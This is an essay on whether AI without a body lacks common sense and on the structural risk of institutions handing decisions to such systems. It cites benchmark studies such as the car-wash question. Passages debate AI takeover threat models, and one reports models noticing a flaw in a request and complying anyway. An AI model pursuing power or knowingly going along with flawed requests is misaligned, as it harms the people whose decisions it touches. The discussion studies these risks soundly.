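# Ungrounded AI and the fragility of institutions that delegate to it

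## The argument from missing bodies and the question it leaves

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use have no bodies. They take in text, numbers and images, and produce text, numbers, images or commands to other software. One school of critics thinks this limits how dangerous they can be, and that fears that AI might one day overpower humanity are exaggerated. People learn how the world works by moving through it, getting hungry, knocking things over and living among other people. The critics argue that a program that has done none of this lacks ordinary common sense and wants nothing.

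Other writers agree that the machines lack common sense but come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They worry about what happens when people hand such machines decisions that call for common sense, mostly in institutions. These are lasting organisations or practices with rules, roles and authority, such as a court, a benefits agency, a bank or a hospital. In an institution, a program's output can become a ruling on somebody's loan or treatment without any robot being involved.

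### What embodiment theorists claim

A *disembodied system* is an AI that acts through text, data and software and has no body with which to continuously perceive and act on a physical world. Examples include chatbots and loan-scoring programs, but not warehouse robots.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first detailed case that programs of this kind were missing something. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus to assess its AI programme and released his pessimistic report in 1965 over the objections of the researchers he had assessed. Those researchers were trying to build intelligence out of symbols and formal rules. Dreyfus thought they had made an old philosophical mistake, the belief that people could in principle write down everything they understand as rules that hold in any context. He drew on Martin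 Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who started from first-person experience, and held that the most basic kind of knowing is intuitive skill. He also thought that even the features of the world that people know depend partly on human needs and actions.

A dictionary can define a chair as a seat with a back. A person's knowledge of chairs also includes the facts that legs get tired, that knees bend one way, and that an empty chair at a stranger's table may or may not be free. Hardly anybody learned this as a list, and it is hard to see where such a list would end.

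In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by other words they didn't understand, and would never get from the words to the things they refer to. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

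His proposed solution began with the senses. A system would form copies of what reaches its sensors, learn which features reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to those features. After doing the same for stripes, it could learn "zebra" from a description alone, as a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it encountered. So words can be connected to the world through other words, provided that some words are connected to it directly.

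*Grounding* is this connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about, made through perception, action or some other reliable link to the world. *Grounded common sense* is the everyday understanding of how things, people and situations work, which embodiment theorists trace to living in a body among others. It is much harder to achieve than grounding alone. A camera and a good learning algorithm might give a machine something like the grounded symbol for "horse" that Harnad describes, but on Dreyfus's view the machine would still have no idea what it is to need a seat.

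### From missing bodies to small risk

All of that is about minds. To get from there to a claim about danger takes further premises. An *embodiment sceptic* is someone who argues from AI's lack of a body to the conclusion that catastrophic AI risk is overstated, and the full argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI systems that people fear are disembodied systems.
2. Grounded common sense comes from living in a body among others, so disembodied systems lack it.
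3. Wants come from having a body to keep alive, so disembodied systems want nothing.
4. An AI catastrophe would require a system that wanted power over people and understood the world well enough to take it.
5. Disembodied systems fail on both counts, so catastrophic risk is overstated.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its proponents emphasize different parts of it. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who spent her career on the philosophy of AI, emphasized that computers don't want anything. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden (2018) argued that robots would not take over, both because they would not be intelligent enough and because they would not want to. In *Robot says*, an essay from the same year, she wrote that nothing matters to AI systems. She argued that computers can't have needs or cravings and so, in her best-known phrase, "couldn't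 care less". A computer has goals only in a thin sense, and The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her description of those goals as "empty of feeling".

Her doubt about intelligence now looks weak. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who shares Boden's view that nothing is at stake for these systems, credits them in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* with gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and predictions of protein structure, all achieved without bodies. The argument therefore depends on the claim about wanting, and it is not clear that this claim is enough. *Meh bots* (2018), a commentary on Boden's lecture, grants that no current computer has anything like human motivation but objects that she says too little about the possibility of a takeover without it. A chess program, for example,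 can win without any desire to win. Boden partly conceded the point when she added that machines, in solving the problems people set them, might find solutions "which don't suit us", and many people who fear AI fear something close to this.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), the essayist Venkatesh Rao tried to show something more ambitious, that fear of AI as a special danger, different in kind from collapsing bridges, is philosophical nonsense. He argued that talk of a superhuman intention or intelligence makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the system, some coherent way in which it experiences a world. Being situated and embodied would make this possible. A situated system has a position in space and time and a boundary between itself and everything else. An embodied one consists of matter that it cares about and tries to protect or extend. Infants are both, and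 they learn to sort their sensations into self and world because there is a world to sort. Rao regarded text and pictures scraped from the internet as a junk-heap, not *about* anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the room. He thought a model that learns from them can have at best something like a dream.

Rao was writing about GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, early generators of text and images, but he meant his argument to cover their larger successors too. Its weak point is the move from experience to ability, because whether a program has subjective experience doesn't obviously settle what it can do.

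Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged a different step in questions that a reader posted under Rao's essay. Even if powerful AI needs a body, engineers can build robots or simulated bodies in virtual worlds. Rao therefore has to believe that nobody will ever make AI this way, that such an AI would not want to harm people, or that it would be unable to. Byrnes rejected all three. He argued that "never" is too strong a claim, that nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI aims people can live with, and that a machine would be formidable if it ran something like a brilliant person's mind a hundred times faster and could copy itself at will. Rao had allowed that a body could make a difference, but he put the chance of reaching dangerous AI that way at about the chance that ghosts are real, and he gave little argument for that estimate.

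Byrnes's reply is a good one for the long run. It is weaker for the period when the systems institutions use have no bodies, which is also when institutions are deciding what to delegate to them.

Lacking a body can also mean being unable to act on the physical world. In *The Myth Of AI*, published in the online magazine Edge in 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap printed assassination drones and thought it made no difference whether disaffected teenagers or an AI sent them out. He saw the danger in the "actuator", the part that touches the physical world, and argued that a society should control its actuators instead of worrying about algorithms. This seems sensible for drones, but an institution is full of actuators that nobody thinks of as such, such as the office that stops a payment or the ward that gives whatever drug is on the chart. An AI without a body can use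 these as soon as the staff act on its output.

The philosopher Joe Cruz offered a more hopeful variant in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which AIs have bodies and develop morals as a result. He was answering Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Cruz replied that this is true only of minds in the abstract, because real intelligence depends on constant exchange with a body and its surroundings. Even a leech needs feedback from the water, without which the nerve cells that drive its swimming fire too slowly to produce a useful stroke. (He admits that some of the famous psychology experiments in this field failed to replicate.) Any generally intelligent AI would therefore have a body and face the conditions from which human morality grew, namely finite resources, the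 need to cooperate in order to flourish, and dependence on a common stock of tools, buildings, knowledge and culture. Cruz concluded that the values of AIs would vary about as much as those of human beings.

That is less comforting than it sounds, because human values have varied enough to include those of tyrants, and Cruz himself lists conflict and deception among the ways two agents can settle competing claims to a resource. He also says that an AI with goals too far beyond the human range would not *seem* intelligent to us, but how we would describe it doesn't settle what it could do.

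Cruz, however, excludes "smart special purpose devices" from his argument, and agrees that people can build them to serve immoral ends. This exclusion is important for institutions because a program that ranks loan applicants or flags benefit claims is a special-purpose device. Even if Cruz is right that having a body would make a general AI share our moral foundations, that would not apply to the disembodied systems already in use.

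### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

When somebody asked Boden about robot takeovers, she took comfort from the fact that machines can't care, but the same fact alarmed her when the subject was the care of people. The difference is that in the second case somebody has given the machine a job. University of Sussex's *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* reports her dismay at the prospect of robots replacing carers, and *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes her view that relying too much on computer "carers" would betray the dignity of the people who use them.

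The philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised the thought in a 2015 essay for Edge, *The Singularity*. He regarded the story of superintelligent machines seizing control as something like an urban legend. The real danger, he wrote, was machines "basically clueless in almost all regards being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People give up this authority voluntarily, in steps that are each reasonable at the time. They hand arithmetic to the calculator, then navigation to the satellite receiver, then diagnosis to a system with a better record than any doctor. Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought, provided that people do not delude themselves about what the machine understands and that they maintain their own skills. He thought the first condition very hard to meet, because people tend to credit machines with more understanding than they have. He also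 warned that people who depend on such aids risk being helpless if the aids shut down.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described what the machines lack by distinguishing reckoning from judgment. *Reckoning* is calculation over representations, however powerful, by a system with no commitment to whether those representations match the world. *Judgment*, in the definition that Mitchell quotes, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must also be appropriate to the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded rather than indifferent, since a judging mind has to be able to tell the world from its own picture of the world and has to care when the two differ.

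A reckoning system can work out from a file that an applicant has missed four loan payments and is a poor risk. To judge the case, someone has to treat the file as a description of a real person that could be wrong. If the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, whoever is judging cares that the error is corrected.

Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that need genuine judgment, and that reckoning would impress people so much that they came to expect only reckoning from each other. His requirement for judgment goes beyond having a body, because a robot with excellent sensors could still be a reckoner if nothing mattered to it. The requirement is also very demanding for humans. A tired official with eighty files to clear before the weekend is arguably reckoning too, and an accurate program might treat the applicants better. Smith's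 distinction clearly describes the mistake of using reckoning where judgment is needed, but he offers no test for which tasks need judgment, so the distinction is less help in finding out whether a particular bank or hospital is making that mistake.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan put the fear more bluntly, in words that Mitchell also quotes: "I am far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence." With the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, he gave a reason for this fear that requires no theory of embodiment. *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2015) describes an algorithm that has learned from millions of small consumer loans and grants them better than human lenders do. It performs poorly when given the loan histories of a few thousand complicated businesses, because it relied on having a huge number of similar past cases. It is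 easy to use such an algorithm outside the range where it works well, and that range is hard to describe. If an executive asks whether a system that does well in Britain will do well in Brazil, nobody has a satisfying answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote that we may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but that we should first worry about putting machines in charge of decisions they lack the intelligence to make.

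Dennett and Boden could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about the fourth premise of the sceptic's argument, that a catastrophe requires a system which wants power and knows how to take it. If people hand over the power, the system needs neither the wish nor the skill. But rejecting the premise is not enough to establish a catastrophe. A clueless machine in charge of parking permits would annoy many drivers without doing serious harm. The argument must also explain how a whole society could end up worse off through many local decisions to delegate (that is, to let a system's output settle a decision in practice, whoever signs it), even if each of those decisions is sensible.

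### Structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) provided a category for harms of this sort. *Structural risk* is risk that comes from how AI changes institutions and incentives, rather than from one accident or one malicious user. The paper observed that most discussions divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. *Misuse* is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. *Accident* is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong.

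Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but still disputed reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. In cases of misuse or accident, a less malicious user or a more careful engineer could have greatly reduced the chance of harm. When the risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour leaves the danger about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

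Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to decide claims. It would be misuse if a clerk rigged the program to cut off a neighbour, and an accident if the program flagged a misspelt surname as fraud. Now suppose the program works fairly well, the agency counts on the savings in its budget, and any manager who insisted on reading the files would fall behind. This part of the risk is structural, because replacing the manager would change very little.

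Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. Investigators later found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe report, that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The car had a body and working sensors, but this grounding gave no protection against the pressures that led engineers to disable the brake.

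The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap, since a fatal crash with bad incentives behind it is both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the same point generally and warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague edges. A structural cause need not excuse anyone, since people chose the program and wrote the budget around it. But in the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

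The sceptics left this category out. Rao accepted that disembodied AIs might misdiagnose X-rays and that trading algorithms might lose billions, but he treated these as normal engineering risks that normal engineering could manage. He is probably right about faulty products. It is much less clear that engineers can do anything about a hospital that has stopped training people to read X-rays, or about the slow loss of human influence that some researchers call gradual disempowerment, since both can happen without any fault in the product.

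*The concession* is to accept, for the sake of argument, the sceptics' premise that disembodied systems lack grounded common sense. The question is then whether this lack would lower or raise structural risk. It could make institutions safer, since a machine with no grasp of the world is poorly placed to scheme for more authority, and officials who know its limits might keep the hard cases for themselves. It could also make them more dangerous, if the machine handles ordinary cases well enough for institutions to trust it but cannot tell when a case is not ordinary.

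## What a lack of grounding would and would not explain

The claim that disembodied systems lack grounded common sense could mean any of three things, and one of them matters much more to a hospital or a bank than the other two.

On the *metaphysical* reading, the system means nothing by its words. This is the complaint behind Harnad's Chinese dictionary. "Penicillin" on a drug chart refers to something for the nurse who reads it, but not for the program that printed it. On the *cognitive* reading, the system has no internal model of the world that it could use to predict what penicillin will do to a patient with an allergy. On the *behavioural* reading, the system fails on cases that a person finds obvious. For example, it books a home visit for a patient whose file shows that she is in hospital.

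A system can perform a task competently even if its symbols are ungrounded. A chess program arguably means nothing by "bishop", but it has an excellent model of the board and rarely makes a move that a beginner would find stupid.

A lack of grounding directly affects an institution only if it changes the system's outputs. Suppose two programs give identical outputs for every claim a benefits agency will ever receive, but only one of them is grounded. Claimants would get the same payments at the same times whichever program the agency bought.

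A legal objection to this is that an agent whose symbols have no tie to the shared world cannot testify or make a contract, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) points out. Courts presumably want a witness who means what she says partly because they can hold her to it, which accuracy alone would not let them do. So the metaphysical reading can matter when an institution decides who may hold a role. But most delegation doesn't give the program a role. The program supplies the answer, an official still signs the letter, and what matters to the claimant is whether the answer is wrong.

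The cognitive reading matters indirectly, through what it predicts about untested cases. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, nobody should trust it with another multiplication, because no rule connects the table's entries, whereas a pocket calculator follows a rule that covers every pair of numbers. Worden likens neural networks to the table, because the only complete theory of a network is a list of its billions of connection weights. He adds that language models have no stable representation of *common ground*, the understanding of physical, social and mental matters that two people in a conversation share.

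If he is right, an agency learns very little from a successful trial. But his argument depends less on grounding than it seems to, because it would apply equally to a robot controlled by a neural network. Nobody has a tractable theory of a doctor's brain either, and hospitals still draw conclusions from exam results.

### Other faults that look the same

Different faults can produce the same bad decision, which makes them hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Suppose the agency's program stops a man's payments because he missed an interview, and he missed it because he was having surgery.

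If the hospital never told the agency about the surgery, the program was *ignorant*. If it misread a scanned 7 as a 1 and put the surgery on the wrong day, it was *inaccurate*. If its developers had tuned it to cut spending, and it stopped the payment despite having correctly worked out why he was absent, it had *misaligned goals*. But suppose the file held both dates, the program read them correctly, and its developers had tuned it only to make correct decisions. If it still failed to connect being under anaesthetic with being unable to attend an interview, it made the kind of mistake people mean when they call a system *ungrounded*.

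The distinction matters because better records would help the ignorant program but not the ungrounded one, which already had every fact it needed. A mistake that looks silly to a person doesn't by itself show that a system is ungrounded, since it can have another cause.

### Epistemia and its critics

A *large language model* is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes its output as a random walk on a vast graph, where each point is a fragment and learned probabilities determine which point comes next. Nothing in the process distinguishes continuations by whether they are true, only by how likely they are.

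They divide human judgment into seven stages and find what they call a fault line at each:

- **Grounding.** People start from sights, tones of voice and social situations, and a model starts from text. It may therefore treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark.
- **Parsing.** People take in a situation, while a model cuts a string into fragments, which can turn "therapist" into "the rapist".
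- **Experience.** People have memories and an intuitive physics. A model has statistics about which words occur together.
- **Motivation.** Emotions and goals direct human thinking, and a model has none of its own.
- **Causality.** People reason about causes, and a model relies on correlations.
- **Metacognition.** People can notice that they do not know something and withhold judgment. A model has to produce an answer.
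- **Value.** People's judgments commit them, because their mistakes cost them something.

Only the first of these is about grounding in the strict sense, though the gap in experience is close to it. The points about motivation and value are roughly Boden's. So even on this account, anyone who blames a particular error on the lack of a body has several other possible causes to rule out.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc call the resulting condition *Epistemia*, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. A user gets an answer and a feeling of knowing, although nobody has weighed the claim against evidence. They hold that the problem persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. They distinguish Epistemia from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. They argue that automation bias presupposes a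 source that could in principle deserve trust, and they don't think a language model is one.

Quattrociocchi and his coauthors are not entirely clear about where the fault lies. The paper calls Epistemia architectural and denies that it is a psychological quirk. Quattrociocchi's own popular article in Scientific American, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. A hospital could do something about staff who are too easily impressed by fluent prose. If the fault is in the architecture and would remain even if the system were perfectly accurate, the hospital can do little except stop using it.

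The same article describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to outside facts and earlier events. Quattrociocchi compares the models to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports and never encountered a body. If this doctor's diagnoses were as good as anyone's, the remaining worry would presumably be that her record with typical patients is weak evidence of what she would do with an unusual one. People can test for this because it concerns her behaviour.

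Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object that it compares a person whose colleagues, instruments, archives and institutions catch mistakes with a bare model, without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Individual people also reason badly about causes and express unjustified confidence, and much of human reliability comes from arrangements that compensate for this. A telescope does not perceive anything as an astronomer does, and this does not make astronomy any worse. Cabitza and Colombo would rather ask which operation people have delegated, under what constraints, and who remains responsible for checking. This moves the question from the machine to the institution, which seems right, though it is only reassuring if the institution keeps the people who do the checking.

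A more direct reply is that people and models differ only in calibration, meaning how well they judge when they are confident enough to answer. Any finite reasoner has to act on uncertain evidence, using some rule for how much confidence is enough. People tune that rule through the consequences of their mistakes and models tune it through statistical patterns, but both can withhold an answer when confidence is too low.

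The calibration reply is a good objection to the claim that models must always answer. A model can output "I can't tell from this file", and an agency can send every file that gets this answer to a human. This works only if the model gives that answer on the right files. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) scores models on this ability, giving zero both to a model that declines every question and to one that declines none.

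Its findings partly support each side. Fabricated evidence led AI agents to commit to answers on questions that nobody could have answered. When twelve models made decisions about shares, their stated confidence in 257 committed calls hardly separated good calls from bad ones, and was so badly calibrated that giving the average success rate every time would have scored better. Yet the paper also concludes that the models have a usable judgment of what is knowable but do not use it when deciding whether to answer. Larger models were not reliably better. So the inability that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe is probably not absolute, but an agency still could not safely rely on its program to flag doubtful files.

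### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the person would need the car there to wash it.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single try, 42 recommended walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. One model got it right the first time because it had calculated that walking pollutes more than driving, since replacing the calories burned takes energy. Another suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

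Wunderlich also had a polling firm ask 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others probably clicked through without much thought. Still, more than a quarter of the respondents, all of whom have bodies, got the question wrong, so it is a weaker example of what "any human" finds obvious than it first appears. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll on the company's site, 36 of 49 models still chose to walk.

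Counting right answers to a question like whether to walk or drive to a car wash can make a model look more or less grounded than it is. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model might answer "drive" because the car has to be there or because driving is usually the safe recommendation. Changing one fact can distinguish the two. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they should walk, and a model that still recommends driving was not basing its original answer on the need for the car.

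They built 100 such pairs, which differ by a small edit such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Human raters agreed on the right action in each version. The score, *selectivity*, is the probability that a model picks the more demanding action when the hidden condition applies, minus the probability that it picks that action when the condition is absent. A model that always plays safe therefore scores zero. These are some of their results:

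| | Picks the demanding action when needed | Picks it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, although the raters' score is inflated because Li and colleagues used their ratings to choose the items. Claude Opus 4.6 would look perfect on an ordinary test. All ten models more often applied absent conditions than missed present ones, which a reader would not expect from the car wash joke. A benefits program with the same tendency would err mostly by demanding unnecessary documents.

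Another of their experiments, on seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, shows more about what goes wrong. It varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car has to be there at any distance, so a model that used this fact as a person does would favour driving throughout. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance along the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh got the original question right, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car counted as one more consideration, which a short enough distance could outweigh.

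Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, compiled 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility among irrelevant numbers. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve scored below 30%. But Wu and colleagues kept questions because a strong model had failed them, so these figures are very weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. In the two families where they tested successive flagship models, the newer model did better, by about ten points for Claude Opus and four for GPT.

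These results are surprising given what the same kind of system can do elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a later model than any in these two studies. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Models' mathematical ability is a problem for the view that every kind of ability needs a body, but not for the view that only *worldly* sense does. Whether a proof is valid depends on the symbols and the rules, not on unstated facts about a physical situation. For institutions, this means that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. An official can't safely assume that a system that can do research mathematics can also handle a change of address.

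### Is grounding what is missing?

There is some evidence that it is. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on several kinds of hidden condition. The models did worst when an object had to be physically present, averaging 61.5% correct, compared with 82% to 93% for conditions such as opening hours or what a service offers. Embodiment theorists would have predicted this, since people learn that an object has to be present by arriving somewhere without one they need. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern on the trap questions, avoiding 30% of the traps about missing physical prerequisites and 63% of those about rules. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the physical traps than on those about rules.

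However, models often seem to have the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a model mentioned the problem with a request and went along with it anyway. One model, GLM-5.1, did this in 86% of the cases where it had noticed the trap. When the researchers asked again without the misleading task, the models often produced the relevant common sense. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it.

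Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reached a similar view by varying the instructions given to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials of each version. Given only the car wash question, the model was right 0% of the time. Adding physical details, such as the car's model and where it was parked, raised this to 30%. A template that made the model write out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, though it added no facts about the car. If the model had simply lacked facts, the details should have helped more than the template.

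Perhaps this would not have impressed Dreyfus. He never thought that common sense was a stock of facts, and a system that can state the relevant fact on request but fails to use it when it matters is quite close to what he described. Its ability to state the fact is evidence that it isn't ignorant and that it has some model of cars, but it may still lack a practical sense of relevance.

Dreyfus thought no set of rules could supply the missing sense, so it would count against that view if a few lines of instruction did. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the template that scored 100% inside a ten-line prompt scored between 0% and 30% inside a 60-line prompt of the sort a company would use in a product. Li and colleagues also found that a prompt which raised GPT-5.4's ordinary accuracy by nine points did not improve its selectivity. All of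 Jo's trials used the version of the question in which driving is correct, so they cannot show whether the template taught the model to notice the car or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

Other explanations for a model's mistakes have nothing to do with bodies. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research that traces basic failures to attention that spreads too thinly over complicated tasks, and to training that rewards likely continuations over careful reasoning. Some of the researchers it cites also point to the lack of embodied experience. Because a model has all of these features at once, we can't tell from its mistakes alone which is responsible.

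A better test would keep the structure of the car wash question but remove the physical world. Suppose somebody wants a colleague to proofread a report, and can either send a short text message or write an email with an attachment. The text message is quicker, but the colleague needs the report. If models fail this question as often as the car wash question, lack of bodily experience is a poor explanation for either failure. If they pass it but still tell people to walk to the car wash, the explanation is much more plausible. A more decisive but far more expensive test would be to train two models that differ only in that one also learns from acting in a physical or simulated world, and then compare their selectivity on paired questions.

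For now, it seems reasonable to accept a limited form of the behavioural reading. Many current systems fail in some cases where an unstated condition should override a conspicuous detail, and they may fail even when they can state the condition. An institution can rely on this description without knowing whether having a body would have helped the systems avoid these failures.

### Grounding without a body, and bodies on the way

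The concession as the sceptics state it also assumes that grounding needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026) deny this in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, where they argue that symbols can be tied to things that are not physical. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that a program could have all four without a body. Prediction does not even require grounding, since language models predict without it. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it can do this in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one.

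Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money and can use the internet, write its own tools and keep notes. It might sell code fixes, see which work pays best and do more of that. They acknowledge that the argument depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, and that physical intuition may well require a body. Their disembodied agent also still relies on someone with a body, a cooperative human who transfers money and gets it past websites that block bots.

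Some evidence that interaction helps comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio, a software company, notes that the model had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps and older models did not, so comparing their scores is unfair. The adapter doesn't invalidate the score itself, which a system without a body achieved by trying things in small, new environments and learning how they work.

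For an institution, it matters what a system is grounded in. A program that learns from a benefits agency's database could become very well grounded in that database, learning which entries trigger an error and which payments bounce. But it would learn about hunger only as far as hunger shows up in the records. Ma and Narayanan are probably right that a system can be grounded without a body, but the agency's decisions are about people's lives, and grounding in files is not the same as grounding in the lives they describe.

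The other option is to wait for robots. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether general chat models with no robotics training could control robot bodies. On a good run, a model could walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze, or pick up a plate and set it on a stove. None could control a humanoid robot without separately trained movement software. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 on a combined measure across bodies and tasks, and the later Mythos Preview scored 0.389, so progress is fairly quick.

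This would less obviously help with benefit claims. A model does not learn anything lasting just by steering a robot for an afternoon, and even one trained on years of robot experience would have to apply what it learned about plates and stairs to a decision about a man who missed an interview. Embodiment theorists expect such transfer because they think abstract understanding develops from bodily skill. If anything, Anthropic's experiment found transfer in the opposite direction, since models that had learned mainly from text and other recorded data could move a robot's legs, though unreliably.

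## Delegation: why institutions rely on systems that lack common sense

An agency that buys a claims program today will get one without a body, and probably one with the patchy common sense that the car wash questions exposed. How much this matters depends on how much the program determines the agency's decisions. An official's signature on a decision is weak evidence of what determined it, because the signature only identifies who is answerable. Yet agencies usually argue that the program determines nothing because an official signs every decision.

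We can test whether an agency has delegated a decision in practice by asking what the official would have done if the program's output had been different. In the case of the man who missed his interview because he was having surgery, the agency had delegated the decision if the official would have followed the program's recommendation whether it was to stop his payments or to continue them.

How often officials agree with the program does not by itself show whether they check its recommendations. An agreement rate of 98% could mean that officials approve whatever appears on the screen, or that most files are easy and a careful person would reach the same answer alone. To find out which, the agency could give some officials the file without the recommendation, or plant a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the officials approve.

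### A ladder of delegation

A program can have more or less authority over the man's payments:

| Rung | What the program supplies | What happens if the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A summary of his file | No decision |
| Recommendation | Advice to stop his payments | No decision |
| Default | An order to stop his payments on Friday unless someone objects | His payments stop on Friday |
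| Decision | An order that takes effect at once, and a letter telling him so | His payments have already stopped, and he has to appeal |

Authority can move up this ladder even if the rule that officials decide never changes. At first an official reads the whole file and checks the summary against it. The summary is nearly always right, so she stops opening the file for routine claims. Her manager notices that claims now take her twelve minutes instead of forty and raises her quota. After that she has no time to open the file for unusual claims either, and the program's advice has become a default that nobody chose. Automation bias would speed this up, but the higher quota could cause it even without that bias.

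Even the lowest level of delegation can settle a decision. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined a tool that collected medical evidence for veterans' high blood pressure claims. According to Fox News, more than a quarter of the 60 claims reviewed ended in a wrong decision. The tool had missed relevant information and identified false evidence. It made no recommendations, but an employee who relies on a summary can't consider a blood pressure reading it leaves out. VA officials replied that the system was at an early stage and had handled under 8% of such claims nationwide.

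### Would incompetence limit itself?

There is a good argument that institutions' reliance on these machines should not worry us much if the machines really lack common sense. A system without common sense will fail, and the institution using it will see the failures and withdraw it, or at least restrict it to work it can do. Over time, only systems that deserve authority will keep it. Plenty of bad products disappear this way, and an embodiment sceptic could add that the more obviously clueless a machine is, the faster it will disappear.

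Such a system will fail, but that alone does little to support the argument. A program can fail on odd cases and still make fewer mistakes overall than the office it replaced. Its manager would then have a good reason to keep it, even if people with unusual lives justifiably complained. The argument holds only if whoever controls the contract judges the failures bad enough to outweigh the benefits, which is a much stronger condition.

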